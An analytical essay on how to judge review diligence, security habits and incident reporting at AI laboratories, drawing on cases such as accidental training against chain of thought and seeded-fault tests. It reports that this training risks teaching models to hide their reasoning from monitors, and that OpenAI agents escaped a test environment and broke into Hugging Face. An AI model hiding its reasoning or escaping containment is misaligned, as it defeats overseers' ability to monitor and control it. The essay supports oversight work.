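In April 2026, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Safety researchers read it for signs that the model intends to misbehave. If the process that scores a model during training has access to this text, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well but hides what it is doing.

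Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally exposed the chain of thought to scoring in about 8 per cent of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same technical error had affected the earlier models Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed fewer than one in 10,000 episodes for Opus 4.6. Redwood Research also lists an earlier case involving Opus 4, which it attributes to unclear priorities about whether to avoid this kind of training at all.

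Redwood Research suggests, in what it describes as wild speculation, that many groups may have been building training environments in parallel, with nobody responsible for checking that all of them kept the reasoning away from the scoring. That could explain the errors without anyone having been inattentive. Redwood estimates that someone could have noticed the larger error in a few hours, and that a process for catching most such errors would have taken one person a couple of weeks.

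Redwood Research says that a check of 100 random samples would probably have revealed the larger error, provided the person checking knew what to look for. If 8 per cent of episodes have this error, 100 random samples have a greater than 99.9 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Even a reader who overlooked half the faulty samples would find at least one about 98 per cent of the time. However, 100 samples would have less than a 1 per cent chance of including the smaller error.

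So a careless reader is an unlikely explanation for the larger error. It seems more likely that nobody was doing such a check, or that the people doing it did not know that exposed reasoning was a problem. Disengagement may still have contributed, for instance if people saw the need for a check and did not bother to propose one, but overwork or a poor division of responsibility would explain their silence equally well. Redwood Research adds that Anthropic did not rely heavily on the chain of thought in its safety case, so the errors may not be typical of its work on things it considered more important.

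The April post also praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. Redwood Research later reported in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that OpenAI had made a similar mistake in training some of its recent models. When two companies make the same error, a shared technical difficulty seems a more likely cause than low morale at one of them. To establish the cause, an investigator would have to find out who was responsible for the check, what instructions they had and how much time they were given. Whether managers ignored a warning is a separate question about reporting.

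### Five measures and how people can game them

No single measure is enough to tell whether people are reviewing carefully. The table lists five measures and gives, for each, a possible cause of a bad result other than careless review and a way to get a good result without careful work.

| Measure | Possible warning sign | Innocent explanation | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per review | Reviewers approve long changes within seconds | They read the change earlier, in another program | Leave the page open |
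| Share of reviews with substantive comments | More approvals have no comment | The work has improved or the queue has grown | Post trivial or AI-written comments |
| Rejection rate | Reviewers reject less | Authors submit better work | Reject harmless changes over small details |
| Later-found faults | More faults turn up in approved work | The laboratory ships more, or searches harder | Relabel faults as requests for improvement |
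| Seeded-fault tests | Reviewers catch fewer planted faults | The planted faults were harder | Warn colleagues, or flag everything |

To measure time per review, the laboratory should count only the time someone spends actively reading. Elapsed time can be misleading, because a change can wait in a queue for two days and then get 30 seconds of attention. At the firm studied by He and colleagues, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to merging, even as human review became thinner across the company.

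Comment counts are becoming a less reliable sign of careful review because AI can write the comments. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 23 per cent of those asked about their use of AI for review had it write and post comments without editing them. A better check is to read a random sample of comments and judge whether each one shows that its author understood the change.

The rejection rate alone doesn't show how careful reviewers are, because it also depends on how many harmful changes are submitted. Suppose 20 of 1,000 changes are harmful, and reviewers reject only changes they recognise as harmful. A reviewer who catches 90 per cent of the harmful changes rejects 18, and one who catches 60 per cent rejects 12. But if authors improve and only 13 of the 1,000 changes are harmful, the reviewer who catches 90 per cent also rejects about 12.

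Faults found after approval are the measure closest to what the laboratory cares about, but they turn up late and only if somebody looks for them. A fault in a rarely used safety control might stay hidden until the control is needed. The laboratory can check sooner by having an experienced person reread a random sample of approved items without seeing the original verdict.

All five measures become less informative if managers turn them into targets. A team that has to comment on 40 per cent of its reviews will write the comments whether or not it has found anything worth raising.

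### How many faults get through

Suppose that 20 harmful changes arrive for review over a year. On average, a reviewer who catches 90 per cent of them misses 2, and one who catches 60 per cent misses 8. A second reviewer can greatly reduce the number missed, but only by reading the changes. In the table, both reviewers are assumed to be equally good when they read the changes.

| Arrangement | Missed if each catches 90% | Missed if each catches 60% |
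|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 2 | 8 |
| A second reviewer who always defers to the first | 2 | 8 |
| A second reviewer who defers half the time | 1.1 | 5.6 |
| A second reviewer who judges independently | 0.2 | 3.2 |

When two reviewers work independently, the chance that both miss a change is the product of their miss rates. If each misses 40 per cent, both miss 16 per cent, or 3.2 of the 20 changes. Double review therefore gives the most protection when both people are attentive, but it deteriorates faster than single review when both become careless. If each reviewer's catch rate falls from 90 to 60 per cent, a single reviewer misses four times as many changes and a pair misses 16 times as many.

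Two reviewers are rarely fully independent, even if neither defers to the other. *Errors in visual search* found that people's misses were close to random when targets were clearly visible, but they tended to miss some hard-to-see targets consistently. A second review should therefore help most with obvious faults, and two reviewers with the same training may both miss a subtle one. Hiding the first verdict from the second reviewer would reduce deference, but it would not help with faults that neither knows how to recognise.

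### Seeded-fault tests

A seeded-fault test places known faults in review material to estimate directly what share of faults reviewers catch. Evans and colleagues did this with mammograms and proposed it as a routine quality check. A laboratory could use faults from its own past incidents, such as a test transcript in which the model eventually complies with a dangerous request, or a code change that quietly turns off logging. The test should also include harmless items, because otherwise a reviewer who flags everything would get a perfect score.

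Someone outside the team, possibly an external assessor, should keep the list of planted faults. The system must also stop any planted fault that a reviewer approves from reaching a product or a training run. Evans and colleagues blocked their fictitious cases from official interpretation and told a radiologist that a case was fictitious only when the radiologist tried to enter a final abnormal report.

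The laboratory should introduce the faults slowly, because a sudden run would make faults seem common and could make reviewers unusually alert. Staff should know that tests take place but not when, because secret testing would damage trust once people found out. The radiologists had all agreed in writing to take part. The laboratory should report results for groups and use them to improve the work, because colleagues will soon start warning each other about tests if a missed fault can cost someone their bonus.

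Planting faults may do little by itself to improve review. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies for missing rare targets, including having two people search together. Only bursts of common targets with feedback helped, and they also produced more false alarms. Planted faults are probably most useful to a laboratory for measuring how careful its review is.

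That measurement is imprecise when few faults are planted. If reviewers catch 24 of 30 planted faults, their observed catch rate is 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent Wilson confidence interval runs from roughly 63 to 90 per cent. One reviewer could therefore be missing about 2 to 7 of the 20 harmful changes in the earlier example. With 120 planted faults and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to between 72 and 86 per cent.

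These intervals assume that reviewers miss faults independently and that the planted faults are about as hard to find as real ones. If a few people review most of the items, or if all the reviewers had a bad week, the true uncertainty is larger. A fall from 27 to 21 planted faults caught out of 30 could be chance, so the laboratory should run another round before drawing any conclusion about the team.

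## How to check everyday security practice

A disengaged employee weakens everyday security through small lapses, often months apart, and never has to sign a form confirming that they paid attention. For example, an engineer copies test data to a personal cloud folder because the approved transfer tool is slow. A manager forgets to tell IT that a contractor has finished, so the contractor can still log in. Someone postpones a security update every morning for six weeks. An analyst closes the fortieth alert of a shift without opening it because the first 39 were false alarms. Someone pastes a password into the wrong chat channel and deletes the message without reporting it.

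These shortcuts all save effort immediately, and usually nothing bad follows. Busy and committed people take them too, so a laboratory that finds them still has to work out the cause.

### Why staff break security rules

Most of the research consists of surveys of employees in ordinary organisations. *Seeing the forest and the trees*, a 2017 meta-analysis by Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy, combined 25 studies of why people follow security policies. For each of 17 kinds of factor, it gives a standardised effect size, which measures how strongly the factor is associated with compliance. Zero means no relationship, and a negative number means that compliance tends to be lower when the factor is higher. These are ten of the 17.

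| Factor | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Employee's attitude | 0.57 |
| Personal norms and ethics | 0.54 |
| Belief that other people expect compliance | 0.54 |
| Commitment of top management | 0.47 |
| Certainty that a breach would come to light | 0.41 |
| Organisational support | 0.33 |
| Expectation of punishment | 0.33 |
| Severity of punishment | 0.11 |
| Rewards | 0.05 |
| Time and trouble of complying | −0.33 |

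Rewards and harsher punishments had little to do with compliance, while the chance of being caught was moderately related to it. This gives some support for checking more often rather than punishing more severely. Time and trouble were negatively related to compliance, which suggests that a laboratory should also look at how awkward its rules are to follow. The same researchers later extended the analysis to 95 papers.

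Engagement is not one of the 17 categories. "Attitude" in this literature usually means a person's opinion of following the policy, and someone can approve of the policy while caring very little about the job.

The studies are also weaker evidence about behaviour than they appear to be. Twenty-one of them measured what people intended to do. Only five measured actual compliance (one measured both), and they did so by asking people whether they agreed with statements such as "I comply with the policy". Someone who believes that everyone ought to follow the rules will probably agree, but may still be weeks behind on software updates. Results were also weaker for specific rules. The effect of other people's expectations was 0.63 when researchers asked about security policy in general, but 0.20 when they asked about a particular behaviour, such as updating anti-virus software.

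Herath and Rao (2009), in *Protection motivation and deterrence*, looked at commitment to the employer, which is closer to the subject here. They surveyed 312 employees at 78 organisations and found that more committed staff were more likely to say they intended to comply with security policy. This is again a study of intentions, and commitment to an employer is not the same as energy for the work. I would treat it only as a reason to check security practice where engagement is low.

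People can also get tired of security itself. For *Security Fatigue* (2016), Stanton, Theofanos and colleagues interviewed 40 computer users and found many of them weary of passwords, warnings and advice. Some avoided decisions, chose the easiest option, or assumed that nothing they did would make a difference. They were members of the public, whose data is worth much less to a foreign government than a laboratory's. But a researcher who enters a login code 15 times a day could easily react the same way and still be devoted to their research. Requiring fewer login codes might help that researcher more than improving morale would.

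### Burnout and cheating in the US missile force

The US Air Force's nuclear missile force is a better-documented example of low morale and rule-breaking in the same workforce. In the winter of 2012–13, researchers from the research organisation RAND held confidential discussions with about 100 launch officers, guards, maintenance workers and others. They found low job satisfaction, distress over staff shortages and faulty equipment, and burnout, according to an Associated Press report in the Lincoln Daily News. They scored burnout by how often people reported its symptoms, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The Associated Press's *Study Shows Nuclear Force Feeling ‘Burnout’ From Work* reports that RAND also noted in its draft that the force's court-martial rates in 2011 and 2012 were more than twice the Air Force's overall rate.

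In January 2014, the Air Force announced that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on their monthly proficiency exams. *A year later* (Lowther, 2015) describes how investigators discovered the cheating by accident, when they found test material on airmen's phones while looking into drug use. The first count was 34 officers. Sixteen had received answers by text message from one colleague, and another 17 knew about the cheating and did not report it, according to the Center for Public Integrity. *ICBM Force Leaders Removed from Command in Cheating Scandal* (Jacobson, 2014) reported that by March the number who had cheated or kept quiet had risen to 79, about four in ten of the 190 crew members Malmstrom had at the time of the first count. The Air Force removed nine leaders from command, and the wing commander resigned.

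The burnout and the cheating occurred in the same force within about a year of each other, with other lapses in between. At another base, a crew member left a blast door open for a food delivery while his colleague slept, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom*. Malmstrom's wing failed a safety and security inspection in August 2013, according to the Daily Herald's *Reported troubles in the nuclear force*. Some of the alleged cheating occurred that month, according to the Defense Department's *34 ICBM Launch Officers Implicated in Cheating Probe* (2014).

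Nobody showed that burnout caused the cheating. That would have required comparing burnout among officers who cheated and officers who didn't, preferably before the cheating began. RAND's study could not make that comparison because its participants spoke in confidence and came from several occupations. It is also unclear whether the burnout or the cheating came first, because one officer in a later focus group said the cheating had gone on for years. Working in a unit where everyone cheats and nobody admits it could make people cynical.

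There are two other good explanations for the cheating. One is that the Air Force demanded perfection. An Air Force investigation led by General James Holmes criticised that demand as unrealistic, and the service planned to relax it, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Air Force seeks less perfection in its nuclear missile corps*. The other is that leaders seem to have tolerated the cheating. In focus groups described by Slate (2014), 60 per cent of participants said their squadron leaders knew, and many crew members thought the rewards justified the risk. An officer who cheats to get a perfect score and a promotion still cares about their career, even if they don't care about the missiles.

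The Air Force tested its officers every month, but the tests did not reveal that many of them were sharing the answers. An AI laboratory that measures security practice through tests could miss similar problems.

### Known weaknesses at OpenAI and Anthropic

The fullest public account of security practice at an AI laboratory is a Reuters investigation of OpenAI from November 2026, which NDTV republished. It appeared shortly after prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room, but most of it concerns ordinary weaknesses. Five people familiar with the company said it kept most of its code in a single shared repository. Anyone with access to the code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Much of the company's research documentation had been on Slack and the code-hosting service GitHub.

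Three people also told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools. These included sandboxes, closed environments where researchers test new models. Employees often modified the tools for their own work, and nobody consistently tested the changes for security problems.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain the model weights. It also said it now reviews its internal tools regularly. Reuters did not name its sources or say when the reviews became regular, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the problem remains.

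In July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI tested part of this arrangement by using a Claude model to exploit a flaw in Discourse, the third-party service that hosts OpenAI's community forum. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* attributes the flaw to an outdated software component. The researchers obtained sign-in tokens from the forum. Such tokens let a person use a service without logging in again. Some belonged to OpenAI employees and also worked on ChatGPT, through which the researchers could read files in the shared repository.

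Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI* reports that the hackers proposed a harmless change to a documentation file as proof that they had broken in, and nobody accepted it. OpenAI said it found only "limited reads" of its private repositories, and it narrowed what the tokens could do. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours of hearing about it.

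Anthropic had its own intrusion a few months later. Researchers at the startup Cathedral Systems spent several days trying to break in directly and failed. They then used AI agents, which got in through third-party business software in less than 12 hours, as TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* describes. The agents reached Slack messages, meeting transcripts and salary information, but not source code or model weights. Anthropic said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of breaking the rules of its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find security flaws.

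RAND's best-known advice to laboratories would not have prevented either intrusion. For a report on protecting model weights, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. Its recommendations include keeping the weights on a small number of monitored systems, authorising fewer people to use them, and running an insider-threat programme. Most people who work with weights don't need to copy them, so a laboratory can put the weights behind an interface that makes copying difficult. But RAND did not cover source code, and it noted that a model's architecture is harder to protect than its weights because it is much smaller and more people need to know it. A laboratory could follow the advice on weights closely and still have the kind of shared repository that Reuters described.

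### Neglect, priorities or design

Taken one at a time, most of the weaknesses in these accounts have a more likely explanation than careless staff.

| Weakness | Could staff neglect explain it? | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wide access to OpenAI's code | Hardly, since some staff complained about it | System design, which management left in place |
| Untested changes to OpenAI's internal tools | Partly, if engineers skipped checks they knew about | Management priorities |
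| Forum tokens that worked on other OpenAI services | Possibly, if someone overlooked it during set-up | System design |
| Outdated component in the forum software | Not by OpenAI staff, if the supplier maintained it | The supplier's maintenance |
| Flaws in Anthropic's business software | Only if staff skipped checks on suppliers | Suppliers' flaws and weak oversight of suppliers |

The evidence about management priorities comes mainly from people who disagreed with management. Staff told Reuters that leaders cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. In September, the New York Times reported that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of model tests, and that the executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible (DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*). OpenAI said it takes such concerns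 seriously. The account is more credible because several people described the same priority to two news organisations, though some of them may have spoken to both.

Staff who care about security may still stop checking a sandbox if they mistakenly think it is strong enough. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's president, Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that the company had underestimated what its models could do in a real attack.

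Opinions also differ on the Anthropic case. According to Inc. Russia, Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, said the case exposed a gap in how Anthropic deals with outside software suppliers and that the company could have done better. Other researchers described it as a basic security failure in third-party software rather than a sophisticated attack (Independent en Español's *Startup de inteligencia artificial logra hackear a Anthropic*). A basic failure might mean that someone neglected to check a supplier, or that nobody had the job of checking.

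One weakness in the New York Times report does look more like neglect. Independent researchers said OpenAI at first disregarded their reports of security flaws. A disengaged employee might well ignore such an email, but so might an employee with 500 to read, many from people hoping for a reward. OpenAI says it acted immediately on the flaws researchers raised, and its quick response to Hacktron supports this in at least one case.

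None of this rules out disengagement at either company, because the reports came from employees who cared enough to complain, and those who had stopped caring would have had little reason to talk to reporters.

An assessor inside a laboratory can learn more by looking at the history of each weakness. If someone asked for time to fix it and a manager refused, the cause is management priorities. If a careful person following every rule would have left the same gap, the cause is the system's design. Neglect is a reasonable explanation only if the rule was clear and easy to follow, and the person responsible knew about it and had enough time.

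### What to measure

Many companies report the share of staff who have completed security training because the figure is easy to collect, but it is a poor measure of security practice. An employee can leave the video running in another window or get the quiz answers from a colleague, as the Malmstrom officers did with a far more serious exam. Even completing the training honestly may make little difference. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) found no significant relationship between recently completing annual security training and falling for simulated phishing emails. The study covered ten phishing campaigns sent to more than 19,500 employees of a US healthcare organisation.

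**Access audits** should start with the systems that matter most, such as those that hold model weights. The assessor takes a random sample of permissions and asks what each person last used theirs for. If 6 of 60 are unnecessary, the estimated share of unnecessary permissions is 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 to 20 per cent. The laboratory can also run a seeded-fault test to look for signs that managers approve access lists without reading them. It adds a few names that clearly don't belong, using accounts with no real access, and counts how many the managers remove.

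**Time to revoke access** is the time between someone leaving or changing jobs and losing the last permission they no longer need. The median can hide long delays. Suppose 20 people change teams, and the laboratory removes unneeded access for 18 of them after one day and for the other two after 90 days. The median is one day, but those two account for 180 of the 198 days of unnecessary access. Delays for people who move within the company are more informative than delays for people who leave, because a payroll system can close a leaver's account automatically, while a mover's old permissions often last until a manager remembers to remove them.

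**Patch delay** is the time between the release of a security fix and its installation. The laboratory should include machines that still lack the fix when it measures this delay. If 90 laptops install an update in three days and 10 never do, an average based only on completed updates will be three days and will leave out the 10 that are still exposed. Updates that a person must install are better evidence of staff effort than automatic ones. The Discourse case is also a reason to record who is responsible for updating software that a supplier runs, since a survey of staff laptops would not have found that flaw.

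**Phishing tests** are most useful when they count reports as well as clicks. Suppose 200 people receive a fake email, of whom 10 click the link and 30 others report it. Three months later, 4 click and 12 report. The report rate has fallen from 15 to 6 per cent, so the fall in the click rate from 5 to 2 per cent may not be an improvement. The second email may have been harder to recognise, or people may have stopped reading their email properly, which also reduces clicks. The two emails therefore need to be about equally difficult. The laboratory should also count how many of the people who click go on to report the email, which directly tests whether staff admit a mistake.

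**The Human Aspects of Information Security Questionnaire** (HAIS-Q), which Parsons, McCormac and colleagues introduced in 2014, has 63 statements on seven subjects: passwords, email, internet use, social media, mobile devices, handling information and reporting incidents. It measures knowledge, attitude and behaviour separately for each subject. This is more helpful than a single question about following the rules, because staff who score well on knowledge but badly on behaviour probably don't need another course. In a later experiment with 112 students, Parsons and colleagues found that people with higher scores were better at dealing with phishing emails. However, the results depend on what people say about themselves, and the questionnaire contains nothing specific to AI, so a laboratory would have to add its own questions about model weights and test environments.

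Observed behaviour is the best check on those answers. An observer can walk through the office at different times and count unlocked screens, or see how often staff let a stranger follow them through a secure door. An outside team can also try to break in. In November 2026, for instance, OpenAI announced that Cathedral's researchers would test its defences, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. But a break-in test mostly shows whether the systems hold, and provides little evidence about staff habits.

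In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, RAND researchers Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared possible systems of oversight and expected self-regulation to provide the least security, partly because companies would adopt standards unevenly. Their strictest option includes audits, in-person inspections and government attempts to break in. Outside inspectors have less reason to overlook an unlocked screen than the user's colleagues do, but staff tend to tidy up when they know an inspector is coming. As with seeded-fault tests, staff should know that checks take place but not when.

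## How to tell whether staff still report incidents and concerns

A laboratory often learns about a failed safeguard or a strange test result only because the person who saw it told somebody. That person has to notice the problem, think it worth mentioning and be willing to mention it. Someone else then has to record the report and act on it. Disengaged employees are most likely to miss the problem or not care about it. But engaged employees can also notice problems and not report them, so a low number of reports is poor evidence about engagement until an assessor knows where reports are being lost.

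### Futility and fear

In a 2001 paper on how employees respond to unfair treatment, Craig Pinder and Karen Harlos distinguished two kinds of silence, quiescence and acquiescence. Quiescent employees know that something is wrong and that they could speak, but fear the consequences. Acquiescent employees have accepted the situation and more or less stopped thinking about alternatives. Pinder and Harlos expected acquiescence to be harder to reverse. A frightened person may speak once it seems safe, but someone who has given up must first start caring again.

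Van Dyne, Ang and Botero (2003) similarly distinguished acquiescent from defensive silence, and added prosocial silence, which is keeping quiet to protect other people or the organisation. AI laboratories need some prosocial silence, because staff have to keep model designs secret. But staff could also get into the habit of keeping quiet about problems the company would want to hear about. Prosocial silence can also mean covering for a colleague. The 17 officers at Malmstrom who knew about the exam cheating may have been protecting friends, or they may have been afraid. Van Dyne and colleagues warned that observers often misjudge the motive for silence because they have so little behaviour to observe.

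Only acquiescent silence, in which people don't report because they expect nothing to happen, looks much like disengagement. An anonymous channel does little for these people, though it may help those who are afraid to report.

Many people have more than one reason for staying silent. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees, and 85 per cent could recall an important issue that they had felt unable to raise with a boss. The most common reason was fear of being seen as a complainer or troublemaker. About a quarter said that speaking up would be futile, and a similar share feared retaliation. The sample was small and included no one from an AI laboratory, but the mix of motives there seems likely to be similar.

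A laboratory can ask about fear and futility separately in its staff survey, using statements such as "I could report a safety problem without harming my career" and "If I reported a safety problem, someone would look into it". If 80 per cent agree with the statement about their career and only 35 per cent with the one about follow-up, futility is the more likely problem. A jump in reports after the laboratory introduces an anonymous form would suggest that fear had kept people quiet, although the new form might just be quicker to fill in.

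### How an ignored report can silence a committed employee

Suppose an engineer notices that an AI agent has tried to reach a forbidden website. She spends an afternoon collecting the logs and writing a clear report, and nobody replies. She now has a reason to expect the same result next time. If managers had acted on two of her previous four reports and then ignored three in a row, the share of her reports that led to action would have fallen from a half to two in seven. Colleagues who saw this happen can draw the same conclusion without writing a report themselves.

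The staff who report most are often the most committed, and they also have the most chances to see their reports ignored. If they stop reporting as a result, they may still be enthusiastic about their own research, so their engagement scores might barely change while the laboratory loses some of its best sources of information.

Ignoring a report is different from rejecting it with an explanation. If a manager explains that the website was a harmless test server, the engineer has a reason to trust the process, even though her report led to no changes.

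The laboratory can check whether ignoring reports discourages staff from reporting again by comparing people whose first report got a proper answer with people whose first report got none. Suppose each group has 20 people, and 12 of those who got an answer report something else within a year, compared with 4 of those who didn't. The laboratory then has a good reason to start answering the reports it has been ignoring. The comparison doesn't prove that the missing answers caused the difference, because managers may be more likely to answer experienced staff who would have reported again anyway.

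### Warnings at OpenAI

Two OpenAI employees emailed executives to warn about poor monitoring of model tests months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The New York Times saw the messages and reported the exchange in September. The executives had prioritized speed to release the models on time, and the employees said no extra security measures followed. Two employees also said that staff had raised similar concerns for months, including questions about OpenAI's software for managing day-to-day safety, and that the company had dismissed them or acted too slowly.

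Reporters saw the messages, which is good evidence that the employees gave the warnings and that executives gave this answer. The claim that nothing changed depends on the newspaper's unnamed sources. OpenAI's spokesman said the company has internal channels for reporting safety issues. Nobody has shown that better monitoring would have prevented the break-in.

The executives did reply, so they had received the warning but disagreed about priorities. That may make little difference to an employee deciding whether to send another warning.

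Outsiders also had trouble getting a response. In September, the security analyst Patrick Wardle and his team reported a flaw that exposed users' private chat logs. He said the report sat in OpenAI's official programme until he contacted the company's security chief and friends who worked there, all of whom responded. If internal channels work the same way, a new contractor who knows nobody will have more trouble being heard than a senior researcher with the same concern.

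There is also evidence that OpenAI listens to its staff. In late September, the company made the costly decision not to release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised security concerns. But this came after the Hugging Face incident had attracted worldwide attention, so it is weak evidence about how executives treated warnings in the spring.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped their test environment. If staff missed the signs, the cause might be poor monitoring or inattention, but if they reported the signs and managers did nothing, reporting worked and the response failed. Bonta also blames an internal culture that puts growth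 and speed ahead of safety.

OpenAI's spokesman responded that the lawsuit singles out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The claims about culture remain allegations, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that no court had ruled on them.

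### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was also its technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident independently.

The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, which the Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The Information, a technology news site, had reported on 1 September that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of the model's reasoning. To find the source of the leak, OpenAI's security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. On some of the phones, the team found conversations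 with an outside safety researcher on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with disappearing messages switched on. OpenAI dismissed the three a week later.

The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in an open letter (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*) and in social media posts. All three deny leaking confidential information. The table compares the reasons they say OpenAI gave them with their own explanations.

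| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | Researcher's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and the rules were still developing |
| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it |

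OpenAI says that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, the company also said that the mishandling went beyond the employees' work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said that the company did not object to Wang's access to the email account in itself, so it is unclear what OpenAI thinks Wang did wrong.

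Both sides agree that OpenAI fired the researchers after an investigation and that some of them used Signal. The researchers' safety concerns are also well documented. They had argued inside the company against designs that would make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, and Balesni had discussed a related proposal with a board member. It remains unproven whether they broke a rule seriously enough to justify dismissal, and whether their outspokenness influenced the decision. Both could be true, because a company may enforce a rule more strictly against employees who have become inconvenient.

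The blogger thezvi acknowledges in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that legal, ethical and practical constraints could prevent OpenAI from explaining the firings, although he says most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers.

The dispute's effect on reporting depends on what the remaining staff believe, whichever side is right. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in the dispute and was relaying what others had told him, so his account is a reason to investigate but doesn't measure how common this fear is. An OpenAI research leader told staff in a memo that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns and that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

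According to thezvi, current OpenAI employees had not commented publicly on the firing of three colleagues. They could have been afraid, following legal advice, or satisfied that the dismissals were fair. Some of the silence may be new, since 394 OpenAI employees had signed Pacing the Frontier, a public letter calling for slower AI development, a few months earlier. But signing a letter with hundreds of colleagues is much less risky than defending three people the company has just fired.

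Wang's case could discourage staff from reporting their own mistakes, which is a particularly useful kind of report. She says she accidentally opened a sensitive email, told the executive within minutes, and asked IT again to remove her access. If colleagues believe this mistake contributed to her losing her job, the next person to open the wrong file may close it without telling anyone. Someone inside OpenAI could look for this effect by comparing how many of their own mistakes staff reported before and after October.

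The researchers asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Vague rules can keep staff silent even when nobody intends to punish them, because careful people will avoid anything that might be forbidden. Anthropic's instructions to its staff about METR are easier to follow. The Journal reports that employees should share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures.

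Outside assessors may not be much of an alternative to OpenAI's internal channels. Wang fears that staff will be too afraid to tell auditors what is happening, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) explains that, under the embedded assessments OpenAI announced in November, one of the assessing organisations must involve the company before any substantive conversation with an employee not on a pre-approved list.

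### Two resignations

David Robinson, OpenAI's former safety transparency lead, explained in an essay for The Atlantic why he left after more than three years at the company. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* summarises the essay. Robinson argued that OpenAI fixes safety problems only after they appear, whereas aviation and nuclear engineering rely on planning and redundancy. As evidence, he cited the Hugging Face incident and a later one in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent.

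Robinson wrote that he should have stayed to fight for a fundamental change, but that the speed of work inside the company made this next to impossible. He seems to have been held back more by futility than by fear. In Hirschman's terms, he chose exit and then used voice from outside. His essay is good evidence of what one well-placed employee thought, but it does not show how many colleagues felt the same or whether managers had ignored any particular report.

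Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September is weaker evidence about whether staff report concerns. According to the Journal, METR's findings on the Hugging Face incident alarmed him, and he resigned days later with a public warning that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity. He was reacting to an incident at a rival company and to the direction of the industry, and nothing in that account suggests that Anthropic had ignored a report from him. NDTV reported that he left before his shares vested, so the prospect of money did not keep him.

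Neither man was disengaged in the usual sense, since people who have stopped caring rarely give up a well-paid job to warn the public. Resignations like these can help an assessor decide which teams to interview. But they are too few, and the people who resign are too unusual, for the assessor to estimate how many of the remaining staff are withholding concerns.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI require AI developers to report serious incidents to the authorities. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the deadlines for California and the EU.

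| Rules | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Protection for staff who raise concerns |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No retaliation against certain safety staff, and an anonymous internal channel at large developers |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | None of its own, though the state's general labour law applies |
| EU Code | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | No retaliation for informing the authorities, and a yearly reminder of the whistleblower policy |

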